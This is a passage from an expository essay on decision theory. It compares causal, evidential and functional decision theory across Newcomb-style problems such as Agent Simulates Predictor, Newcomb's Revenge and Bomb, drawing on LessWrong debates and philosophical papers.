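| 100 | $990,099 | $10,901 |

Quick and Slow would earn the same amount in every round, and so would the counting program and the calculating program, because this predictor looks only at what an agent has done. By contrast, the predictor with a time limit would always leave Slow's box empty.

Taylor referred Leong to asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which she helped to devise and which counts ASP as a fair problem. The fullest account of ADT here is *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which LessWrong credits to the user Diffractor. ADT represents a decision problem as a function that takes an agent and returns a payoff in each round. In the original version of the theory, a problem is fair if agents that choose the same act get the same result. The exact condition allows for uncertainty by requiring that agents whose acts are close enough in expectation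 also have close expected payoffs.

ASP meets this condition when the predictor learns and the amount in the box is proportional to the probability it assigns to one-boxing. If the predictor gives one agent a 99% chance of one-boxing and another 98%, and both one-box, their payoffs differ by $10,000. As the predictor learns that the two agents act alike, the difference shrinks towards zero. The limited predictor problem fails the condition because Quick and Slow choose the same act in every round, yet their payoffs remain $1,000,000 apart.

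ADT assumes that the rounds go on forever and that the agent learns, at least approximately, its payoff after each one. The theory evaluates each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally cover series in which one choice affects what the agent can do later. The original version also required agents and payoffs to converge, which excluded most games one could define, even predicting a sequence of bits. The results hold in the limit, so they don't guarantee that the predictor will have learned anything by a particular round.

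The condition also allows "evil" problems like those in provability logic. In Diffractor's example, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes an agent following your decision theory would not take. One box is shiny, and you value it at $10. You expect no money either way, so you take the shiny box, while followers of other theories take the plain box and get the $1,000.

Diffractor tried to exclude such cases by calling a problem "regret-free" if an agent that optimises for it would do no better in it by optimising for a different problem. The shiny-box problem isn't regret-free, because your theory would do better in it by mistakenly optimising for a world that rewards taking the plain box. A version in which the predictor examines whoever is actually choosing is regret-free, and everyone in it gets $0 or $10. But Diffractor found this definition inadequate as well, because it still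 allows problems that systematically disadvantage other theories. So the fact that ASP passes the original condition is weak evidence that it is fair, though the condition does identify a real difference between a predictor that learns and one that stops at a deadline.

A fair series can still be hard to learn from. Suppose an agent nearly always one-boxes but occasionally tries two-boxing, at moments the predictor is too weak to foresee. Each time, it finds the box almost full and earns $1,000 more than usual. So it two-boxes more often, the predictor lowers its forecast of one-boxing, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round. Diffractor reports that a standard decision theory based on logical inductors fails in this way. ADT can avoid this by estimating what the policy "always one-box" would earn if the predictor were forecasting that policy, provided the agent learns to use the right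 description of the problem.

### What if there is only one round?

The crude learner has no information in the first round, so it puts $500,000 in the box for everyone, and the two-boxer gets $1,000 more than the one-boxer. In a series of problems, the predictor responds to agents' policies only after it has seen some rounds.

Kosoy accepts one-boxing against a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. If the predictor only analyses the source code and ignores those choices, she expects her learning agent to settle on two-boxing, and she was never convinced that this version of ASP is fair. She once joked about a one-line "predictor" that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a code comment to the effect that it defects only because it knows you will. The comment has no effect on what the program does, and Kosoy suspects that a sufficiently weak predictor is no different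 from this program. Abram Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for an agent to care about, and was willing to test agents on versions of ASP with learning instead of the purely logical ones.

But he did not think repeated play removes the difficulty. An agent may face its last predictor, or care so little about the distant future that $1,000 now outweighs a fuller box later. Against the crude learner, having a last round makes little difference in a series of a hundred. Two-boxing in round 99 gains $1,000 but takes $9,901 out of the box in round 100, so an agent that values both rounds equally two-boxes only in the last round. A predictor that reasons about the agent, however, can foresee this and leave the box empty in that round. The agent then has no reason to one-box in the round before, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier round in turn.

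Demski (2018) suggests in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* that the earlier rounds need not take place. The paper treats a single decision as the latest in a series of similar ones that the players can study by calculation, including the same game played by versions of themselves that have had less time to think. If the versions of Slow with less time to think reliably one-box, a predictor could expect Slow itself to one-box without running it for two million steps.

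Kosoy objected that an agent far more powerful than the predictor could calculate the forecast and contradict it, so it is hard to also assume that the predictor is likely to be right the first time. Demski replied that the agent could contradict the forecast but has no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know on a first meeting that the predictor is reliable. The agent might have met many similar predictors before, but then this meeting is again one of a series.

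Imagining a series of smaller versions of the agent helps in a single case only if those versions resemble the real agent and the predictor takes them into account. A commenter on Demski's post doubted that two agents would always have the means or the incentive to imagine the same series. Leong's complaint still applies if the predictor instead requires a proof, because an agent with a reliable record of one-boxing gets nothing when the proof is too long.

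### Is a realistic problem a fair one?

Others who answered Leong's question were less inclined to defend ASP as it stood. Slepnev thought it did not seem fair in spirit and fit none of his three classes of fair problems, though he left open whether someone could find a better class that includes it.

Wei Dai proposed instead that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem. ASP would qualify because it is a simplified form of bargaining. Leong replied that the real world can be unfair, and that some games give other players a reason to eliminate anyone who becomes too rational. Some employers turn away applicants because of their surnames, but those applicants' lower earnings are no evidence that they make bad decisions. Dai's standard is a good reason to work on ASP, but it doesn't show that an agent's earnings in ASP measure the quality of its decision theory,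 which is what Leong wanted to know.

In another reply, Gordon Seidoh Worley objected to predictors that never make a mistake, because as far as anyone knows they are physically impossible. ASP does better than the usual Newcomb's problem by this standard, since it needs only a predictor of modest ability.

An agent using Dai's combined theory would first identify the kind of problem it faces and then choose a suitable method. But identifying the problem takes time, and these problems penalise agents that take too long. Suppose a program needs 4,000 steps to recognise a limited predictor, and the predictor stops after 3,000. The program will identify the problem correctly but too late, and the best it can then do is take both boxes for $1,000.

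Leong makes the related point in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that code for handling more situations makes a program run longer and may stop it from choosing the best option. If a program tests for ten kinds of problem in turn, at 4,000 steps each, it may need 40,000 steps to reach the right one. Its programmer can put the test for limited predictors first, but that delays the program's answer to every other problem, some of which may have deadlines too. In ASP the program must also recognise the problem before it calculates the prediction. An agent in a long series can do this work in early rounds and remember the result.

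### Predictors that decline to play

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Finnveden's post, asked what a predictor should do when an agent can manipulate it. If the predictor starts to scheme, it becomes just another agent pursuing its own ends, so he suggested that perhaps it can only give up. Refusing to play with agents it can't predict is one way for the predictor to give up completely.

It is also the only response the predictor could make that costs a two-boxer money for being unpredictable, because she loses even the visible $1,000.

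Whether it is unfair for the predictor to refuse to invite an agent depends on when the problem begins. If it begins when the agent sees the boxes, every player is predictable, payoffs follow choices as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and no player has a special complaint. If it begins when the predictor decides whom to invite, agents with the same policy can earn different amounts, as Quick and Slow do.

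An agent who never receives an offer never chooses between the boxes, so her $0 doesn't show whether she would have chosen well. Slow, in the limited predictor problem, does make a choice, and a better one was available after the deadline. Anyone who compares decision theories by their winnings must therefore decide whether to count agents who receive no offer. Suppose 10,000 agents of each of three kinds approach a perfect predictor, which can predict every quick agent but only five of the slow ones.

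| Kind of agent | Number who play | Average among players | Average among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick one-boxers | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Slow one-boxers | 5 | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| Quick two-boxers | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Among the players, meaning the agents the predictor agrees to play with, slow one-boxers do as well as quick ones and a thousand times better than two-boxers. But they do worst of all when the average includes everyone who approached the predictor. The average among players is the right figure for someone who already has an offer and wants to know which boxes to take, but it is badly misleading for a programmer deciding how long her agent should deliberate, because it leaves out everything an agent loses by being slow. She needs to know how many agents the predictor turned away, which she can't learn from a record of the games it played.

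## What do these cases show about causal, evidential and functional decision theory?

The best-known argument against CDT compares how much money one-boxers and two-boxers take home. Philosophers call it "Why ain'cha rich?", after the question a one-boxer might put to a two-boxer who claims to be more rational. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the argument runs as follows:

1. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.
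2. They all faced the same problem, and they all wanted as much money as possible.
3. If the followers of one theory reliably make more money than the followers of another in the same problem, and money is all they want, their theory gives better advice.
4. EDT and FDT recommend one-boxing, and CDT recommends two-boxing.
5. So EDT and FDT give better advice than CDT, at least in this problem.

Causal decision theorists accept the averages but deny that everyone had the same options. Suppose 1,000 people of each kind play.

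| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Whether the box is full or empty, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same situation. They are poorer on average because nearly all of them found an empty box, and nobody with an empty box can get more than $1,000. On this view, the one-boxers had better options, but each made a slightly worse choice by giving up $1,000.

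Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) makes this reply sound less comfortable. Professor Causey works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him when he does, and would shock him slightly harder if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it never shocks him, and it plays a pleasant melody if he touches it anyway. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. He gets a shock each time, and he has never heard the melody and doesn't expect to. He can say that he only ever had a choice between two shocks and took the milder one, but the first-year students, who leave the outlets alone, are never shocked.

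The theories disagree about how finely to divide people before comparing their average payoffs. Causal decision theorists divide people by everything their choice can't affect, including what is in the box. Evidential decision theorists divide people only by what they know when they choose, and therefore take one box when the box is opaque and both when it is transparent. Functional decision theorists divide people by whatever doesn't depend on their decision procedure. Comparing averages can't settle which division is right, because each theory already assumes one.

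### When the predictor fails on some agents

Suppose that a fifth of one-boxers and a fifth of two-boxers are unpredictable, and that the predictor is always right about the rest. With the default "two-box", one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $1,000. With the default "one-box", one-boxers average $1,000,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Under either default, one-boxers average more than two-boxers as long as less than 99.9% of each group is unpredictable.

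Among the unpredictable agents alone, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers under either default. A causal decision theorist can therefore use the argument from winnings herself, and her opponents can't object that the two-boxers are responsible for what was in their box. EDT and FDT also tell an agent to two-box if she knows she is unpredictable.

### Two arguments that don't compare groups

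The second half of Elga's play is embarrassing for EDT instead. Professor Evidentia wants to spare her visitor pain, yet she prepares to give her an electric shock. A week ago, a device predicted whether she would. If it predicted that she would refrain, it gave the visitor 20 shocks then, and otherwise it gave none. Evidentia reasons that the visitor's total will almost certainly be one shock if she gives the shock now and 20 if she refrains. The visitor remembers last week and tries to tell her what happened. Evidentia covers her ears, because if she knew, she would have no reason to give the shock, and the device would have predicted that she would refrain.

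Elga thinks this case has the same structure as the outlets, so nobody should call both professors irrational. He suspects that the stories mislead us in at least one case, perhaps because we half believe that the outlets and the device are ordinary ones. An FDT agent would also give the shock if the device had modelled her procedure. She wouldn't need to cover her ears, because her policy would be to give the shock regardless of what she heard.

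*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes choices in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money in expectation. Suppose a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. If she buys one, his prediction is right 75% of the time, so the box she buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time and she loses 25 cents on average. But he predicted that she would buy at most one box, so she must think that at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. An agent who follows CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, so she buys it.

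This argument is harder to answer than the comparison with one-boxers, because the agent could always have kept her money. But it depends on her being predictable. A buyer who picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't foresee makes at least 50 cents on average.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Some philosophers advise people to become one-boxers now, in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, replies that being a one-boxer could also cost them money in other situations. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again sees a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but a demon has predicted what she would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. The demon put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to two-box there, and left the box empty if it expected her to one-box.

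Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, since that choice only affects whether they get the visible $1,000. If the demon judged correctly, someone who would one-box in the original problem gets $1,000, and someone who would two-box gets $1,001,000.

Schwarz says that the Revenge is no more far-fetched than the original problem, and that we can't know which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world. If an agent will face exactly one of the two problems, with perfect predictors, one-boxers do better only if the original is more than about 50.03% likely. A commenter on his post answered that people constantly reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that such everyday cases may look like Newcomb's problem only if we assume that people care about nothing but money or prison years. People also care about integrity, reputation and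 each other.

The Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between it and the original problem, since both demons give a million to people they believe have a certain disposition. *On Functional Decision Theory* adds that "depends on" has no neutral meaning in this definition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and if it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem itself is unfair.

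### What counts as doing well?

Schwarz's wider objection is that a theory's success depends on how we measure it. Two-boxers do better among people who see a million in a transparent box, while those who would take one box do better among everyone the predictor examined. Schwarz admits that selfish FDT agents often do better on the second measure, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He concedes that he can't prove this is the right test.

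The two measures differ most in Bomb, a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right. Otherwise Left is empty. Right is always empty, and taking it costs $100. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees the bomb in Left and reads in a note that the predictor expected her to take Right. According to CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, while according to FDT she should take Left and die.

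Taking Left looks like an excellent policy unless the agent values her life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars, because it kills her once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases and saves her $100 in the rest. But an agent looking at the bomb gets none of those savings, which occur only in other possible cases. The predictor's failure matters because an agent who would take Left faces a bomb only if the predictor fails.

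Schwarz's Procreation case is meant to show that FDT can do badly even over a whole life. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and he lives a worse life than a CDT agent would. A commenter objected that all the man's ancestors would need the same reason to have children, so the story doesn't explain how the family began. Schwarz answered that he meant only a probable link between father and son, which doesn't need an endless line of ancestors.

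### The defenders' answer

The dispute revived in 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He uses a case much like Newcomb's Revenge and adds that FDT doesn't maximise average winnings. In the smoking lesion problem, he says, EDT agents smoke less and so tend to be healthier. This point is weak. If people abstain because they follow EDT, and not because they lack the lesion, they will have the lesion as often as anyone else. His stronger objection is that the argument from winnings assumes what it needs to prove, namely that the disposition that wins the most also produces rational choices. A causal decision theorist can grant that people disposed to refuse blackmail do better, and still hold that paying is rational once the threat has been made.

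*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends the comparison for problems that meet four conditions:

- The agent gets to make decisions.
- The predictor can simulate her perfectly.
- She knows everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations she might be in.
- The predictor can see what she does but not which theory she follows.

Under these conditions, an FDT agent in the Revenge knows that a simulated copy of her will face what looks like Newcomb's problem, and that the demon rewards two-boxing there. She can therefore two-box in both the simulation and reality and receive $1,001,000. She loses the million only if the simulated copy believes it is in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, which violates the third condition.

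If predictors may deceive copies in this way, one can also construct "Newcomb's Apology", in which the demon fills the box for people who would *one-box* in the original problem. The FDT agent then gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent $1,000. The reply gives the Revenge and the Apology equal weight, so they cancel out, leaving the ordinary problem, which favours FDT.

A commenter pointed out that a copy isn't much use to the demon if it knows that the real agent will face the Revenge. On seeing Newcomb's problem, it can tell that it is a simulation, so its choice no longer shows what the agent would do in a real Newcomb's problem. The author responded with an example in which the copy doesn't know this. An agent might face either a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 and $1,000 at stake, or a Revenge worth $1 billion that depends on what she would choose in the small problem. If she cares equally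 about both, FDT tells her to two-box in the small problem, so her choice there depends on which other problems are possible.

Schwarz argued that we need a view about which problems an agent may meet before we can compare dispositions. This example gives his argument considerable support, because it means that FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only given such a view. The equal weights don't supply one. They apply to the Revenge and the Apology, but Schwarz pairs the Revenge with the original problem, and the two dispositions then do almost equally well.

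CDT agents can also earn more than UDT agents when nobody rewards or punishes a disposition. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists an open problem in which random pairs from a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify, play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. With the earlier payoffs and 10% CDT agents, a UDT agent who cooperates averages $1.80 and a CDT agent who defects averages $2.80. The UDT agents still do better than if they all defected, which would leave everyone with $1.

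### Could the agent be the simulation?

Another commenter on the reply argued that its four conditions make CDT and FDT agree. If an agent can't tell whether she is the real player or the predictor's copy, her choice may *cause* the prediction, and a CDT agent should take that into account.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an early version of this argument in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. A person can let her choice depend on anything in her head. She might count the letters in a few words from a childhood memory and take one box if the total is odd. Aaronson argues that a predictor could reliably foresee her choice only if it could foresee everything else about her, and that anything able to do this would in effect contain a copy of her. She therefore can't know that she isn't the copy.

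*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* turns this into a calculation. Let *s* be the agent's probability that she is the simulation, and assume that the simulation wants the real agent to be rich. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which is worth $1,000,000 to the real agent whatever the real agent does. If she is real, one-boxing only costs her the visible $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

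1,000,000*s* − 1,000(1 − *s*),

which is positive if *s* is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. With *s* at one half, one-boxing is better by $499,500. The argument doesn't require backward causation, since the copy chooses before the predictor fills the box.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that he is conscious and the simulation may not be, so he knows which one he is. He adds that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about money for someone else. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his post replied that if the agent can use her consciousness to tell herself apart from the simulation, the simulation is a poor guide to what she will do. This answers the objection about consciousness but not the one about selfishness, because the simulation still has to care about the real agent, and CDT doesn't require it to.

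The argument also fails if the predictor runs no simulation. Then *s* is zero and a CDT agent two-boxes as before. A commenter on Aaronson's post noted that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes she takes, not her whole mental life. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether she had accepted it. But then nobody would need to simulate her, and she would lose the reason to one-box that the solution gave her.

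In the limited predictor problem, a CDT agent who accepts that she might be the predictor's simulation has a reason to one-box only during the first *N* steps. If she is still thinking after that, the predictor can no longer be running her, so she knows she is real and takes both boxes. In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) she never has this reason, because the predictor reasons about her in outline without running a copy of her. FDT can recommend one-boxing even to an agent who is sure she is real, but only if the predictor's outline counts as a model of her procedure.

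### When do two programs run the same procedure?

Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives no answer unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. If the agent one-boxes, FDT requires her to ask what the predictor's program, which differs from hers, would have returned if hers had returned "two-box". Both outputs are mathematical facts, and he sees no fact about how one would change if the other did. Using the correlation between them instead would make FDT a form of EDT. The agent would then one-box even if the predictor only checked her for a gene correlated with one-boxing.

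It isn't even clear when two programs are the same. Bentham's Bulldog quotes an example from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A foreign calculator shows the same digits as an ordinary one, but with a minus sign only when the ordinary one shows none. If a minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do the same calculation in a different notation. Otherwise, the foreign one does the calculation and then reverses the sign. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct.

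A commenter on LessWrong proposes a practical test, which counts two programs as related if knowing what one returns gives you a shortcut to what the other returns. Imagine two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room, whose programs are in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. If one player supposes that her program cooperates, she can infer that the other does too by showing that neither the colour of the room nor the spelling affects the result. The programs don't have to be exact copies or statistically correlated for this inference to work. The calculators are also related by this test, whatever the minus sign means.

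In ASP, the test gives different answers before and after the agent simulates the predictor, even though the predictor is the same. Before the simulation, she may know only that it reasons correctly about her. Supposing that she one-boxes then lets her infer the prediction without simulating the predictor, so she should one-box. After the simulation, she already knows the prediction, so the supposition tells her nothing new and she should two-box. FDT gives a definite answer only if it specifies which of her calculations she should set aside, which is the problem early policy selection is meant to solve.

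Specifying more precisely how similar two procedures are won't help much. In ASP, the probability that the prediction would change with the agent's choice is zero if she holds her calculation fixed and close to one if she doesn't.

FDT's defenders acknowledge the gap. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also accepts that FDT is underdefined and proposes a more definite variant. But FDT's answer is clear enough when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent or a provably equivalent program, so Bentham's Bulldog goes too far in concluding that it never gives one.

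### What does a learning agent settle on?

An agent could avoid these questions by learning from experience which choice brings the most reward. But Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each act, and find that they can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. Such a policy chooses only acts that are best given that the agent follows it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

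Suppose such a learner one-boxes 95% of the time, and the predictor knows this probability but can't foresee individual acts. One-boxing then yields 9.5 on average and two-boxing yields 14.5, so the learner two-boxes more often. This lowers the average reward from both acts, but two-boxing always yields 5 more than one-boxing. The learner's average reward drops from 9.75 to 5.

A causal decision theorist can't take much comfort from this, because the result depends on the predictor and on the kind of learner:

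- **A predictor that foresees each act.** If the predictor is right about each act with a fixed probability, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a learner. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing pays far more on average, so the learner settles on it.
- **A learner that stops experimenting.** It can settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay more.
- **A learner that values whole policies.** Researchers have usually found that such learners settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected value, which in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing.

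A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act it currently rates highest can't follow that policy, so its behaviour keeps changing. Another common kind of learner chooses higher-rated acts more often but still mixes. In a version where Aleppo is the less deadly city, it settled in most experiments if it reduced its exploration slowly enough. It ended up going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is the best policy. Bell and colleagues leave other kinds of learner to later work, including those that build a model of their environment. Such learners might be able to represent the predictor and learn how their own policy affects the forecast.

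### The answers compared

The table gives each theory's answer in the main cases. EDT here is the simple version, which conditions on the act and whatever the agent knows. An asterisk marks a disputed answer, and the last column gives the reason.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor simulates the agent | Two-box* | One-box | One-box | Whether a CDT agent should allow for being the simulation |
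| Newcomb's problem, predictor uses statistics | Two-box | One-box | Two-box* | Whether a forecast from her past choices models her procedure |
| Predictor has certainly used a default | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box | |
| Transparent boxes, Drescher's rule, large box full | Two-box* | Two-box | One-box | Whether the full box might be a simulated one |
| Limited predictor problem, before the deadline | Two-box* | One-box | One-box in time* | For CDT, the simulation argument; for FDT, whether running time is part of the output |
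| ASP, before calculating the prediction | Two-box | One-box | One-box* | Whether an outline of the agent models her procedure |
| ASP, after calculating the prediction | Two-box | Two-box | No agreed answer* | Whether to hold the calculated prediction fixed |
| Newcomb's Revenge | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box | |
| Blackmail, after the threat | Pay | Pay | Refuse | |
| Bomb, with the bomb visible in Left | Right | Right | Left | |
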